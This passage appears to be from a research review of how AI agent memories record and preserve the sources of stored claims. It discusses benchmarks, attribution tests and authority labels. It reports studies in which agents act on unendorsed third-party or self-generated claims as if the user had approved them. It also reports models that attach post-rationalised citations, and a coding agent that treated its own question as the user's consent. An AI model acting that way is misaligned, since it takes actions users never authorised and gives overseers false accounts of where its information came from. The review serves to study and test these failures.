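An agent that kept every original message and worked out a claim's support only when asked would have no record of which messages had led it to book the venue. This is true of any memory that searches raw messages. The agent would also have to repeat the search for every stored claim that a changed source might affect.

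### Ratings against the seven properties

In the table below, "partly" means that some failures of a property would lower one of the benchmark's scores. "Cannot" means that the property could fail without lowering any score, as long as the answers and stored claims stayed correct. No benchmark has the full rating, "tests", for any property.

LoCoMo's ratings assume that the tester keeps the adversarial questions and uses the evidence labels. BEAM's ratings are for its answer scores. HaluMem partly tests sufficiency because a claim with no support in the conversation can't have a sufficient record. MemTrace partly tests persistence because it repeats questions about change as the history grows, but it checks values, not sources.

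| Property | LoCoMo | LongMemEval | MemoryAgentBench | BEAM | HaluMem | MemTrace |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Source identification | Partly | Partly | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |
| Sufficiency | Partly | Partly | Cannot | Cannot | Partly | Cannot |
| Relevance | Cannot | Partly | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |
| Independence | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |
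| Record accuracy | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot |
| Change response | Cannot | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly | Partly |
| Persistence | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Cannot | Partly |

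## Does a stored claim follow from its sources?

Answer scores reveal little about a claim's history, so a tester has to compare the claim directly with its source events. Liu and Zhao did this for 400 unedited memories that two memory-writing systems produced from benchmark conversations, half from LoCoMo and half from HaluMem. Their audit, DerivAudit, counts a memory as supported only if the evidence supports all of its semantic obligations.

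### Missing citations and missing support

Liu and Zhao had language models judge each memory twice. The first time, the models saw only the passages cited by the system that wrote the memory. The second time, they also saw up to 12 passages that a keyword search had found in the conversation before the system wrote the memory, with a limit of 16 passages in total. The passages appeared in date order, with no sign of which ones the system had cited.

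| | LoCoMo | HaluMem |
|---|---|---|
| Memories with insufficient citations | 42.5% | 51.0% |
| Share of those that the wider history supported | 60.0% | 59.8% |
| All memories supported by citations alone | 53.5% | 47.0% |
| All memories supported with the wider history | 79.5% | 77.0% |

Even with the wider history, 17% to 21% of the memories remained unsupported.

A citation can therefore be insufficient either because the record omits a needed source or because no set of sources supports the claim. If the agent stores "Launch is on 10 March" and cites only Ana's rule, the citation is insufficient, but the claim has witnesses, and adding the vendor's email would repair the record. If nobody ever gave a delivery date or a launch date, the claim has no witness and no citation can repair it. A tester who treats every insufficient citation as an invented claim would report at least twice as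 many unsupported claims as Liu and Zhao found.

Checking a memory against more of the conversation can also make it fail. In one LoCoMo conversation, Tim is learning the violin and has been playing the piano again for about four months. According to the stored memory, he has been learning the violin for about four months. The memory passed when the models checked it against only its cited messages and failed when they checked it against more of the conversation. In the database queries that Glavic considers, adding sources to a sufficient set can't make it insufficient, but in a conversation a further message can change what an earlier one seems to mean.

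Models produced the labels behind these percentages. Human reviewers agreed with the labels in 96.0% of a stratified sample, so the labels seem good enough for the broad result. The search is a more serious weakness because it could miss relevant passages, especially those worded differently. When the search had reached its limit, Liu and Zhao classed an insufficient result as unresolved instead of unsupported. They obtained a definite label for 391 of the 400 memories.

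### How supported details become an unsupported claim

One HaluMem conversation describes Sharon Brown as aspiring to establish a sports academy and, elsewhere, describes her social network as supportive. The memory stored by the writing system states that she is actively building the academy and that her network supports this effort. Nothing in the conversation shows that she has started building the academy or that her network supports that particular project.

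Other memories in the sample have similar faults:

- Someone who has done engine swaps on a car and is now learning about body modifications becomes someone who has done both.
- Calvin's deal to continue working with Frank Ocean becomes a new collaboration.
- Sam's frustration with a new phone becomes frustration with his progress in drawing.

Almost every detail in these memories occurs somewhere in the conversation. The error is in the timing or in how the details fit together, so a reviewer who checks whether each name and topic appears in the sources may approve the memory.

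### Why automatic checkers approve them

A developer might ask a model to check each memory before it enters the store. Liu and Zhao tried this with three open-weight models (Qwen3-30B-A3B, Gemma-4-31B and Llama-3.3-70B) on the 391 memories with definite labels, 313 supported and 78 unsupported. The checker was given the citations alone, the wider history, or the wider history with a list of the memory's obligations, and had to answer yes or no.

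| Checker | Evidence shown | Unsupported memories admitted | Supported memories admitted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | Citations | 84.6% | 90.4% |
| Qwen | Wider history | 80.8% | 90.1% |
| Qwen | Wider history and obligations | 76.9% | 90.7% |
| Gemma | Citations | 66.7% | 83.7% |
| Gemma | Wider history | 76.9% | 97.1% |
| Gemma | Wider history and obligations | 59.0% | 93.9% |
| Llama | Citations | 83.3% | 94.6% |
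| Llama | Wider history | 89.7% | 97.4% |
| Llama | Wider history and obligations | 88.5% | 97.4% |

These checkers would improve a memory only slightly. Without a check, 20% of the 391 stored claims would be unsupported. That share would fall to about 18% with Qwen and the wider history, and to between 13% and 14% with the best combination, Gemma with a list of obligations.

Gemma admitted 58.0% of the good memories with poor citations when given only the citations, and 95.5% when given more of the conversation. But with the added context, it also admitted more of the unsupported memories.

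To find out why, Liu and Zhao built 70 sets of matched examples. Each set had valid and invalid claims, with the relevant evidence either close together or scattered through the conversation. The evidence for the invalid claims contained plausible pieces but didn't support the relation between them. When the evidence was scattered, Qwen caught only 8.6% of the invalid claims when it judged each as a whole, and 11.4% when it had a list of obligations.

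In a follow-up with scattered evidence, Qwen accepted 88% of the invalid claims when the plausible pieces were present. When Liu and Zhao replaced those pieces with irrelevant conversation of the same length, it accepted 10% when judging claims as a whole and none when it had the obligations. The distance between passages was therefore not the main cause of the errors. Qwen can detect missing evidence, but it often mistakes related facts for evidence of a connection. Liu and Zhao call this the distributed-evidence paradox: a valid memory may need facts from several conversations, but those facts can also make a false combination look supported.

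In the launch example, the claim "Ana chose 10 March because the vendor was late" would be hard to reject for this reason. The sources mention Ana, the vendor and the date, but do not indicate that the vendor was late or that Ana chose a date.

Checking each fact separately does not solve the problem. On another set of 512 examples, this method caught 16.5% of unsupported relations with Qwen and none with Gemma. If a checker splits "The user moved to Boston because of the new job" into a move and a job, it loses the causal link, and no later step can recover it. Scoring each obligation separately keeps the relation, but this caught 98.7% of unsupported relations with Gemma and only 29.1% with Qwen. A tester therefore has to validate a method again for each model.

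More detailed checking can also lead a model to reject good memories. Liu and Zhao took supported memories and added two or four further obligations, all true, to the checker's list. With four additions, Gemma's acceptance rate fell from 93.3% to 2.6% and Llama's from 97.4% to 35.5%. Qwen's confidence dropped for nearly every memory, but its acceptance rate fell only from 99.4% to 98.1%.

Liu and Zhao attribute this to noise that accumulates as the checker has more to verify, but the passages shown to the checker may not have covered the additions. The additions came from other memories of the same conversation, while the passages stayed the same. The prompt for this kind of check also presents every listed obligation as a claim made in the memory, so refusal would be reasonable for a strict checker. Repeating the test with evidence for each addition would separate the two explanations.

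Models also produced the reference labels, which suggests that models can judge support reasonably well when they follow the more careful labelling procedure rather than give a one-word answer, as the checkers did. Differences between the models could explain part of the gap. Even so, a tester auditing a few hundred memories can use the slower procedure, which a live agent may not be able to run on every write.

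Narrower text checks can catch some errors without judging the whole claim. *FACTWASH* (2026) compares a memory with the conversation behind it and looks for seven kinds of damage. Five concern meaning and involve the loss of a denial, condition, hedge, attribution or date. The other two concern arithmetic: a conclusion kept without its inputs, and a total that can no longer be recomputed. "Launch is on 10 March" would be a conclusion without its inputs if memory had discarded the delivery date and the five-day rule.

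Each of these checks first matches a stored sentence to the source sentence that shares the most content words with it. The launch date would probably match Ben's message, so the checks could miss an error in how the date was calculated from the other two sources. When no source sentence matches, FACTWASH reports the stored sentence as uncheckable instead of passing it, which is a sensible rule for any audit.

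A checker does harm both when it admits a distorted claim and when it rejects a correct one. In another experiment, Liu and Zhao gave a model either a correct memory, a distorted one or none, and asked questions chosen to depend on it. Compared with the correct memory, a distorted one raised the failure rate by 84 to 93 percentage points, and a missing one raised it by 93 to 99.5 points. Large effects are expected with such questions, but they show why an audit should report wrongly rejected claims as well as wrongly admitted ones.

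### What repeated rewriting changes

A claim that follows from its sources when the agent first writes it may no longer follow from them after consolidation. Liu and Zhao measured temporal drift (a change in an event's recorded time) and modality drift (a change in whether the event is recorded as planned, uncertain or real) over four rounds.

| Writing model | Kind of drift | At extraction | By round 4 |
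|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma | Temporal | 8.4% | 69.7% |
| Gemma | Modality | 15.8% | 78.1% |
| Qwen | Temporal | 7.0% | 91.1% |
| Qwen | Modality | 12.0% | 92.6% |

Liu and Zhao caution that this trend is descriptive, not causal. The memories in the sample, the number of passages they cited and the writing model's settings all varied between rounds, so the table doesn't show that each rewrite damages a fixed share of claims. A stronger experiment would follow the same claims under the same settings and compare them with copies that the system did not rewrite.

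*Manufactured Confidence* (2026) also found that consolidation removes hedges from tentative remarks, so that they are stored as settled facts. This led to confident errors in all five models tested. The paper recommends preserving the original degree of certainty when the agent first records a remark. Adding a label later did not work because the models ignored it. If Ben had written "I think launch is on 10 March" and the agent had stored it without "I think", later rounds of consolidation could not have restored his uncertainty.

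Facts can also disappear from memory. *Your Agents Are Aging Too* (Zhu, Ro and colleagues, 2026) introduced AgingBench, which measures how an agent's memory deteriorates over many sessions. A program plants facts in long conversations, so the answers are known exactly. In the main experiments, the agent went through 50 sessions totaling about 122,000 tokens. The table shows the share of unchanging facts missing from memory by the end, for five of the ten systems tested.

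| Memory design | GPT-4o-mini | GPT-6-luna | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Haiku 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive RAG, which keeps the raw conversation | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Mem0, which extracts facts | 10% | 8% | 14% | 24% |
| Notes that the model manages itself | 76% | 9% | 17% | 1% |
| Repeated summaries | 88% | 56% | 22% | 60% |
| Repeated consolidation | 88% | 97% | 30% | 88% |

The systems that keep rewriting their memory within a word limit lost the most. Using a newer model did not reliably help. Claude Haiku 5.5 lost almost nothing when it managed its own notes, but it lost far more than the older Haiku 4.5 when it had to summarise or consolidate.

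Changing the model can cause an agent's memory to lose stored facts. Zhu and colleagues replaced the model at session 30 in some runs and kept it the same in others. In the consolidating memory, replacing Haiku 4.5 increased the loss of stored facts by 64 percentage points. Developers often update their models, so a test of persistence should include a model update as well as further sessions.

If an agent gives a wrong answer in session 50, rewriting is only one possible cause. To find the cause, Zhu and colleagues repeat the question under easier conditions. They first replace the agent's search with a perfect one over its own memory. If accuracy rises, the original search was missing useful items. They then supply the relevant parts of the original conversation. A further rise means the memory had lost the fact or stored it in an unusable form. Any remaining errors occur because the agent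 failed to use the evidence.

Like MemTrace, AgingBench checks values but not sources, so "10 March" would count as a success even if the first consolidation had deleted every reference to Ana, Ben and the vendor. A record could also keep all its links while its date drifts to one the linked sources don't support.

### Did the cited sources produce the claim?

A citation can support a claim without being its origin. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (2024) gives the example of a model that is asked for the capital of Germany, answers "Berlin" and cites a document that names Berlin as the capital. The citation is faithful if the model took the answer from that document, but correct and post-rationalised if the model already had the answer from training and then looked for a document to support it.

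The same problem limits what DerivAudit's wider search can establish. The search can find a passage that makes a record sufficient, but the system that wrote the record may never have used that passage.

Models sometimes attach citations for superficial reasons. Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, had a model answer questions from five passages and cite one for each sentence. They then copied four words from an answer into a passage that the model had not cited, and asked the same question again. In one case, the model had correctly named Heath Ledger as the actor who played the Joker and cited an article about him. After the change, it gave the same answer but cited the plot summary of a Batman cartoon, even though the article was still among the five passages.

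On the four datasets, the citation moved to the altered passage for about 15%, about 14%, 9.1% and 2.9% of claims. These rates may not apply to current agents that write memories, because the experiment tested question answering with Qwen2.5-7B, a small and now old model. It still shows that a citation can change when the basis for the answer has not.

Khan and Bhuyan also explain why such tests need an unaltered run for comparison. In one version, they planted the words in a passage that the answer already cited for a different sentence, and counted how often the new answer cited that passage anywhere. Without the planted words the rate was 100%, because they had selected passages that the answer already cited. With the planted words it was 79% to 90%, which would look like a huge effect without the unaltered run.

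### Removing one source at a time

Leave-one-out attribution tries to find a claim's real sources by experiment. A tester removes one source from the model's input and measures how much less likely the original output becomes. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* (2026) gives the score of source $c_i$ as

$$s_i = \log p(Y \mid C, X) - \log p(Y \mid C \setminus \{c_i\}, X)$$

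where $Y$ is the text that the model wrote, $C$ is the full set of sources and $X$ is the rest of the prompt. A large positive score means that the text becomes much less likely without the source. *Long-Horizon Agent Trajectory Attribution* (2026) applies the same idea to the steps in an agent's history, but averages over the tokens of the output.

To test a stored claim, the tester would restore the input the model had when it wrote the claim, remove one event and run the write again. The score is the drop in the natural log of the claim's probability. Suppose the model writes "Launch is on 10 March" with probability 0.90 when it has all three sources, 0.88 without the vendor's email and 0.85 without Ben's message. The two scores are only about 0.02 and 0.06, because either line of support can replace the other. If removing both lowers the probability to 0.02, the score for the pair is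 about 3.8.

The usual scores can be misleading in this situation. *How Context Attribution Handles What the Model Already Knows* describes a rule for deciding whether a response came from its context or from the model's training. If no source has a positive score, the rule attributes the whole response to training. In the launch example, a little random variation could make all three scores zero or negative. The rule would then attribute an invented product's launch date to the model's training, which can't have included it.

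*Hindsight Memory-PRM* (2026) avoids much of this difficulty by building questions that each depend on one piece of evidence. When the system writes a memory, it records which conversation turns the memory came from, so a tester can delete the one memory linked to the evidence and ask the question again. This gives a clear result for claims with a single source but leaves out claims like the launch date.

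The computation required for leave-one-out tests is becoming less of an obstacle. *Sketching Language Models for Context Attribution* (2026) presents an algorithm that provably estimates the scores for all parts of a prompt to within an error of $\varepsilon$. It needs on the order of $\sqrt{\log(1/\varepsilon)}/\varepsilon$ model evaluations, a bound that doesn't grow with the length of the prompt. However, faster leave-one-out tests still give low scores to sources that can replace each other.

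Testing combinations deals with the low scores, but it may still not show how the agent originally got the date. Suppose the agent copied the date from Ben's message and never did the calculation. When the tester removes that message, the agent calculates the date instead. This result shows only that the agent could get the date without Ben's message.

### Changing a source instead

A more direct test is to change the value in a source and see whether the claim changes with it. Abbas, Zia and Windridge (2026), in *Cited but Unused*, used this method to test whether models took dates and numbers from retrieved passages or from their training. They replaced a value everywhere in the passages with a false one and asked the question again. A model that gave the false value had used the passages, while one that repeated the original value had relied on its training.

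Across six models, 1.2% to 15.7% of the claims with a clear test result came from training. The four larger models attached a citation to at least 89% of these claims, about as often as to claims they took from the passages.

Abbas and colleagues also compared this test with other ways of finding a claim's origin. On a measure where 0.5 means guessing and 1 means perfect separation, leave-one-out scores reached only 0.54 to 0.67, and an automatic check of whether the passages supported the claim did no better than chance. They consider the check's failure structural, since a model that answers from memory tends to cite a passage that agrees with its answer. That argument makes sense for ordinary documents, but it fits their experiment less well because they had changed the passages to contradict the original value. A good checker should have detected the contradiction, so the result partly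 shows that their checker was weak.

For the launch date, a tester could change Ben's date to 12 March and rerun the write:

| New stored claim | Likely explanation |
|---|---|
| "Launch is on 12 March" | The agent takes the date from Ben |
| "Launch is on 10 March" | The agent calculates the date from the email and Ana's rule |
| "Ben's date conflicts with Ana's rule" | The agent compares both, so the test doesn't identify the original source |

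The third result would be good behaviour by the agent but inconvenient for the tester, and it is likely to become more common as models improve. In the experiment by Abbas and colleagues, the largest model, with 14 billion parameters, gave both values and objected to the source in about a quarter of cases, while the smallest models never did.

How the sources are altered also affects the result. Abbas and colleagues at first changed the text of the passages but not their titles, so a model could still read the original value in a heading, which roughly doubled the apparent number of claims from training. They also found that a model with 7 billion parameters kept the original date in 4.6% of cases when they moved dates by two to five years, and in 16.3% when they moved them by 120 to 200 years. A tester should therefore choose a plausible new value and replace every copy of the old one, including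 any in summaries or earlier memories.

### Recording links during the write

Experiments of this kind are too slow to run on every memory. A faster approach is to rely on instrumented links, the software's record of what was in the model's context as it wrote. Unlike a citation that someone adds later, such a link doesn't depend on finding a passage that happens to agree with the claim, but it shows only that the model could have used an item.

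Ouyang and Hou (2026), in *MemLineage*, try to refine these links with weights. Their system keeps a graph in which an arrow runs from each memory in the model's context to the new memory that it writes. Each arrow has a weight between 0 and 1, for which they propose three methods:

| Method | How it sets the weight | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Coarse | Every item in the context gets 1 | Items that the model ignored count as sources |
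| Judge | A second model estimates how much each item influenced the new memory | It needs another model call, and the estimate may be wrong |
| Attention | The system adds up how strongly the writing model attended to each item | It needs access to the model's internal workings |

The coarse method can miss sources because the software takes candidate links only from the most recent memory search. If an agent retrieves the email in one search and Ana's rule in the next, the email may still be in its context when it calculates the launch date, but the automatic links would apparently omit it.

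Weights create a further problem when one memory builds on another. MemLineage treats a link as real only if its weight is above a chosen threshold, and it can follow a claim back to a distant source only if every link along the way passes. Ouyang and Hou tested this with a scripted judge whose weights fell by 30% at each step:

$$w_k = 0.9 \times 0.7^{k-1}$$

The first five weights are 0.90, 0.63, 0.44, 0.31 and 0.22. With a threshold of 0.5, the system lost the original source at the third step. With 0.3, it kept the source through three steps but not five. A threshold that preserves the source through one consolidation can therefore lose it after several.

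The pattern of falling weights was assumed in the test, so it doesn't show how quickly a real judge's scores would fall. The experiment does show why a tester should measure whole chains instead of assuming that accurate single links are enough. Even with perfect weights, the graph, like a flat list of sources, wouldn't mark which sources support a claim only in combination.

In *Delivered, Not Used*, Xu, Li and Xu (2026) studied how far a list of available items overstates what an agent uses when it fixes software bugs. They recorded 8,000 task attempts, using three memory systems in four configurations. For each memory that reached the agent, a model judged whether it was relevant, added anything new, and shaped what the agent did next.

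Depending on the system, the agent didn't use 51% to 80% of the relevant memories. On average, it acted on at most about 4% of the memories in a delivery. These figures are for coding actions, not memory writes, so they don't apply directly here, but they suggest that a record listing every available item as a source could consist mostly of false links.

The judge counted a memory as used only if it supplied a specific fact or instruction that the agent could not have got from anything else in view, or if the agent explicitly credited it or changed direction straight after reading it. A match between a memory and an action was not enough, because an agent that runs the tests after reading a recommendation to do so may just be following normal practice. The judge also looked at earlier steps to see whether the agent had already planned the action.

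Ten memories helped even though they contradicted the available evidence, for example because testing a wrong fix revealed the actual cause of a bug. Of the 16 memories that did harm, only three contradicted the evidence. An auditor who found that these memories were influential would therefore have learned little about whether their content was sound.

Xu and colleagues describe their results as observations, not as proof of what would have happened without a memory. Their software verifies that the judge read the relevant steps, but not that it interpreted them correctly. For stored claims, recorded links and experiments are therefore most useful together. The software can list every candidate source for each write. A tester can then sample claims, change their candidate sources one by one or in combination, and compare each result with several unaltered runs.

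## Does memory keep who said something and what it may be used for?

A stored claim can follow from its sources and still name the wrong speaker or no speaker. Psychologists have long studied the same error in people under the name "source monitoring". *The AI Memory Gap* (Zindulka, Goller and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes remembering an item from remembering where, when and how one came across it. According to the main theory, people work out a memory's source from its qualities, such as perceptual detail, setting, emotion and traces of the mental effort that produced it. When these cues are weak, people rely on how familiar the content feels and make more mistakes.

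Zindulka and colleagues asked 184 people to think of ideas and write a sentence about each, sometimes with a chatbot's help. A week later, the participants tried to recall which ideas and sentences the chatbot had helped with. They had the most trouble when it had helped with only one of the two. Compared with work done entirely alone, the odds of correctly naming an idea's source were 86% lower if the chatbot had helped only with the sentence, and 95% lower if it had helped only with the idea.

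An agent has even less evidence of where a claim came from, because a stored sentence such as "The user lives in Seattle" carries none of these cues. Suppose the agent proposes launching on 10 March, and Ana changes the subject without answering. If memory then holds "Ana chose 10 March for the launch", the agent may later pay for a venue in the mistaken belief that Ana approved the date.

### The same claim from two sources

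In *When Memory Becomes Authority*, Zhan, Guo and colleagues (2026) call this kind of failure "authority collapse", in which consolidation keeps a claim but loses the limits its source placed on its use. Their benchmark, AuthMem-Bench, consists of pairs of histories that contain the same claim and lead to the same later task, but differ only in who stated the claim.

In one pair of histories, a customer asks an airline's assistant about cancellations, and the assistant looks up the policy. In the authorised history, the customer adds, "My home city is Asterhaven." In the other, the lookup instead returns the extra sentence "A third-party report says the user's home city is Asterhaven." The histories are otherwise identical. Later, the customer requests something that depends on their home city without naming it. The assistant should use Asterhaven only after the authorised history.

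Asterhaven doesn't exist, and each pair uses a value that appears nowhere else in the benchmark, so the agent can only get it from the planted sentence. *HabitusMem* (2026) shows why this matters. In one of its pairs, the user buys jasmine tea either for themselves or as a present for a sister. But both histories begin with the user saying they've got into jasmine tea, so a memory that lists tea among the user's interests could be correct in either case.

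Zhan and colleagues combined 50 customer-service histories with seven kinds of source error to make 350 pairs. They ran seven memory-writing prompts, most adapted from Mem0, LangMem, Graphiti and Letta, on seven models. They counted a claim as upgraded if any stored version dropped the source's limits and presented the claim as, for example, an unqualified fact about the user or a standing rule. A GPT-5.6-Luna judge classified the results without being shown which model or prompt had produced them. Other models rechecked 8,686 of its verdicts, including the doubtful ones, and overturned 253 by majority vote.

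The table pools all 49 combinations of prompt and model for the unauthorised histories.

| What the history contained | What memory should not turn it into | Share of claims stored | Share of stored claims upgraded |
|---|---|---|---|
| A third party's report | A fact about the user | 54.6% | 71.5% |
| An outside procedure | A standing rule | 40.0% | 85.5% |
| An unendorsed claim | An operational fact | 21.3% | 77.6% |
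| Mixed evidence from the user and a tool | An unqualified fact or rule | 19.3% | 83.1% |
| A tool's observation | The user's decision | 3.4% | 70.2% |
| An outside suggestion | The user's preference | 15.8% | 20.7% |
| The assistant's suggestion | The user's decision | 27.4% | 47.4% |

### Why a low rate can mislead

Upgrades occurred in 48 of the 49 combinations. On average, the models did not store 74.0% of all unauthorised claims, stored 8.2% with the source's limits intact, and upgraded 17.8%. They therefore upgraded about two-thirds of the claims they stored. The one combination with no upgrades, GPT-5.5 with Mem0's older prompt, stored none of the 350 claims.

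An omitted claim doesn't show whether a writer can keep sources attached to the claims it stores. Leaving a claim out can be sensible, since a third party's report about someone's home city may not be worth keeping. The models also stored the user's own statements more often, at 61.5%.

Two of the prompts have almost equal overall upgrade rates but very different rates among the claims that were stored. One, written by Zhan and colleagues in the style of Mem0, forbids adding provenance metadata. Its upgrade rate is 16.4% overall and 96% among stored claims. The other, adapted from Mem0's newer add-only algorithm, requires the model to attribute information correctly. Its rates are 17.1% overall and 50% among stored claims.

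To separate forgetting from misattribution, Zhan and colleagues put tags around the claim and told the model to store it. This raised storage from 25.3% to 83.5% and upgrades from 21.6% to 55.8%. When they also told the model to preserve the speaker, any uncertainty and whether the user had endorsed the claim, upgrades fell to 9.9% and storage barely changed.

Zhan and colleagues conclude that the main vulnerability lies in the underlying model, but their results only partly support this. Gemini 3.1 Pro upgraded 56.3% of the claims with tags alone and 0.6% with both tags and instructions. It could evidently tell the sources apart and had left them out because the prompt didn't require them. GPT-5.4 mini improved much less, from 54.6% to 29.7%. The tags also drew attention to the one sentence that mattered, and no experiment tested the instructions without them, so a live system might benefit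 less.

These tests evaluate prompts, not complete products. Each memory had a text and a type, such as "fact" or "preference", but no field for a source. Zep can link a plain sentence to the episode it came from, and MemIR can link one to the original passage. Either would fail this test if the sentence omitted the speaker, even though a reader could follow the link to the source. A test of source identification in a complete system needs to check the links as well as the wording.

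### What agents do with the claim

Zhan and colleagues next gave an agent one ready-made memory and the later task, then recorded its first action, so forgetting or poor search could not affect the result. They varied the memory's wording and whether it had a label: "Authorized" for claims the user made or endorsed, "Attested" for the assistant's assertions, and "Unendorsed" for claims from tools. The figures are averages over seven models.

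| Form of the memory | Took the action when unauthorised | Took the action when authorised |
|---|---|---|
| Source removed | 50.3% | 49.4% |
| Source removed, general warning added | 26.2% | 26.1% |
| Source stated in the text | 40.5% | 53.6% |
| Source removed, correct label added | 5.8% | 53.9% |
| Source stated in the text, correct label added | 2.7% | 53.9% |
| Source removed, every memory labelled "Unendorsed" | 5.1% | 5.1% |

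The first row shows the harm from losing the source, but the agents can't fairly be blamed for it, because without the source the two cases contain exactly the same text. An agent could treat them differently only by chance. A general warning that memory may be unreliable makes agents more cautious in both cases but no better at telling them apart.

The third row is more troubling because the agents could read where the claim came from and still acted on it 40.5% of the time. They acted especially often on the assistant's own suggestions. Stating that the assistant had made the suggestion reduced unauthorised actions only from 68.0% to 62.6%.

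Labels worked far better, but the comparison is not quite even because the labelled prompts also explained what each label permits. The prompts that gave the source in the text had no such rules, so an agent may have understood that a third party supplied the home city without knowing that this ruled out using it. Adding the same rules to the unlabelled prompts would show how much of the improvement comes from the labels themselves.

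Some agents disregard labels too. GPT-5.4 mini still took 33.1% of the unauthorised actions when the source was removed and the label was correct. *HabitusMem* similarly found that recording a claim's status doesn't guarantee that an agent will respect it.

In a full run from conversation to action, Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote the memories and later carried out the tasks. Qwen3.7-Max reread the original conversation and picked the message that most directly established each memory, and ordinary code turned that message's role into a label. Unauthorised actions fell from 59 of 350 (16.9%) to none, while authorised successes barely changed, from 139 to 140. On the 70 pairs not used to choose the models, unauthorised actions fell from ten to none.

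The zero result is encouraging, but each case ran only once, and the confidence interval extends to 7.1%. Labels also can't restore missing claims. Gemini had stored only 256 of the 350 claims the user made, which limited how many authorised tasks it could complete.

A larger problem is that the labelling step picks only one message per memory. The launch date was calculated from both the vendor's email and Ana's rule, so no single message establishes it. If the labeller picks Ana's message, the date is labelled "Authorized", even though it also depends on an email that Ana may never have seen.

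A better rule would combine labels the way a provenance polynomial combines clearance levels, taking the most restrictive label within each witness and then the least restrictive of those across witnesses. The email would then make the calculation "Unendorsed", but Ben's separate statement could still authorise the date if Ben is a user with the power to set it. Zhan and colleagues tested a most-restrictive rule in the full run, but they applied it to the whole conversation instead of to each claim's sources, and it blocked every action, including authorised ones.

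### Who decides what a source permits

The permission rules in AuthMem-Bench are a design choice. A direct statement from the user can authorise an action, but a tool's output can do so only with the user's approval. This makes sense for facts such as a customer's home city, and it helps protect against attackers who plant text in a web page that the agent reads.

This policy makes less sense for the penicillin allergy. A remark that the patient typed into the intake chat could authorise a change to the record, but the PDF lab report could not if a tool retrieved it. Many hospitals would presumably want the opposite. Zhan and colleagues give the example of a calendar tool whose output can establish that a time is free but not that the user wants to book it, although their benchmark labels all tool output "Unendorsed". They state that the labels come from a deployment's policy and are not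 an inherent ranking of sources.

The upgrade rate also depends partly on this policy. A shop that trusts its own order database could reasonably store a delivery date from it as a plain fact, but AuthMem-Bench might count that as an upgrade. A tester can avoid the dispute by separately scoring whether the record names the right source, which has a definite answer, and whether the agent then acted properly, which depends on rules that each organisation has to supply.

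The role "user" can also be too broad. If Ana and Ben both write to the agent in a group chat, a role label doesn't distinguish them, even if only Ben may set the date. *GroupMemBench* (Yang, Lai and colleagues, 2026) tested memory systems on conversations with several participants. The best system averaged 46.0%, and a simple keyword search matched or beat most of the others. *SpeakerMem-R1* (2026) addresses this by storing the original messages alongside a separate view of each person.

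### Proposals that nobody accepted

Knowing who said something is not always enough, because a claim can depend on messages from more than one speaker. If the assistant proposes 10 March and Ana answers "Yes", Ana made the decision, but the date appears only in the assistant's message. A witness for the claim "Ana chose 10 March" must therefore include both messages.

*Knowing the User Is Not Knowing What We Established* (Chen, Chen et al., 2026) tests this with 160 scenarios. In one, an assistant offers to decline future sales pitches without asking the user. The user accepts the offer in one history and ignores it in another, and weeks later a pitch arrives. An agent earns a point only if it declines the pitch when the user accepted the offer and asks first when the user ignored it, so an agent that always acts or always asks scores zero.

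The four tested memory systems scored between 0% and 23%, depending on the system and the model. An agent given the full conversation scored at most 14%, so lost text can't be the only cause of the low scores. In 71% of that agent's errors, the evidence it needed was available.

Stating whether the user had accepted each proposal helped more than adding content or reasoning. With its reasoning mode on, DeepSeek-Flash scored 7% when given only the proposals and 73% when also given the status of each one.

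Chen and colleagues also examined what two complete personal agents, Hermes and OpenJarvis, had stored. Of the ignored proposals that reached memory, 86% to 100% appeared as confirmed information or facts about the user. This is much higher than AuthMem-Bench's 47.4% for assistant suggestions. However, the two studies used different agents, models and definitions, so the gap doesn't show that complete agents are worse than isolated prompts.

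Real conversations are harder to score. In WildChat, a collection of chatbot conversations, users gave no response to 24.3% of the assistant's proposals and accepted 41.3% only implicitly, such as by carrying on as if they had agreed. The agents treated implicit acceptance much like no response. A test that includes only a clear "yes" and a clear change of subject will therefore miss many of the cases that require a memory writer's judgement.

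### Can a model recognise its own words?

Software might not need to record which text a model generated and which it received if the model could reliably distinguish them. Ranjan, Sokratous and Odegaard (2026), in *Reality Monitoring in Large Language Models*, tested whether models can do this, using a task from human memory research. A model either copied a complete pair of words or received the first word and generated the second. It then had to classify the second word as given or its own.

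When asked right after each pair, all six models identified all of their own words. Results for given words varied, largely because some models miscopied them. In a second experiment, the models worked through 10 or 20 pairs before any questions. Without feedback, they identified 76.3% of the given words but only 38.5% of their own, so they often attributed their own words to someone else. An agent with this tendency would store its own guesses as the user's statements.

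A model that prefers to answer "given" can score well on given words without being able to tell the two kinds of word apart. Ranjan and colleagues therefore also calculated $d'$, which measures how well the answers separate the two kinds after discounting that preference. A score of zero means no separation. Most models were close to zero without feedback, but Llama 3.3, with 70 billion parameters, scored 2.01 on the shorter lists and 1.62 on the longer ones.

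The models came from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.3 and Llama 4 families, which are small or old by current standards, and lists of word pairs are very different from ordinary conversation. Ranjan and colleagues also used the default context length of the software that ran the models, which may have cut off the earliest pairs. The results therefore can't establish how well a current model would do. But they show that a model that scores perfectly on immediate questions may do worse after a delay, so a tester should put other material between a statement and the question about its source.

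Other experiments found that models were better able to distinguish their own text from text supplied by someone else. *From Simulation to Enaction* (2026) reports that Llama-3.1-70B could tell when someone else had supplied the beginning of its answer. The model's judgment depended on whether the text matched an intended topic represented in its internal state. *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a similar comparison between earlier intentions and the text produced. Such signals could help during a conversation, but a memory loaded in a later session is text, without the internal state that accompanied the original words.

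Errors can also enter before consolidation begins. *Claude mixes up who said what* (Dwyer, 2026) describes a coding agent that wrote itself an instruction and then insisted that the user had given it. In another user's transcript, the agent wrote "Shall I commit this progress?" and treated its own question as the user's approval. Dwyer suspects that the surrounding software labelled the agent's messages as the user's, but reports of similar behaviour in other products leave the cause uncertain. AuthMem-Bench assumes that every message has the correct role. Testers of a deployed agent should first compare the roles in the log with what people typed, because even a memory writer that copies roles accurately will store the wrong speaker if the log is wrong.

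## When a source changes or is withdrawn, do dependent claims change?

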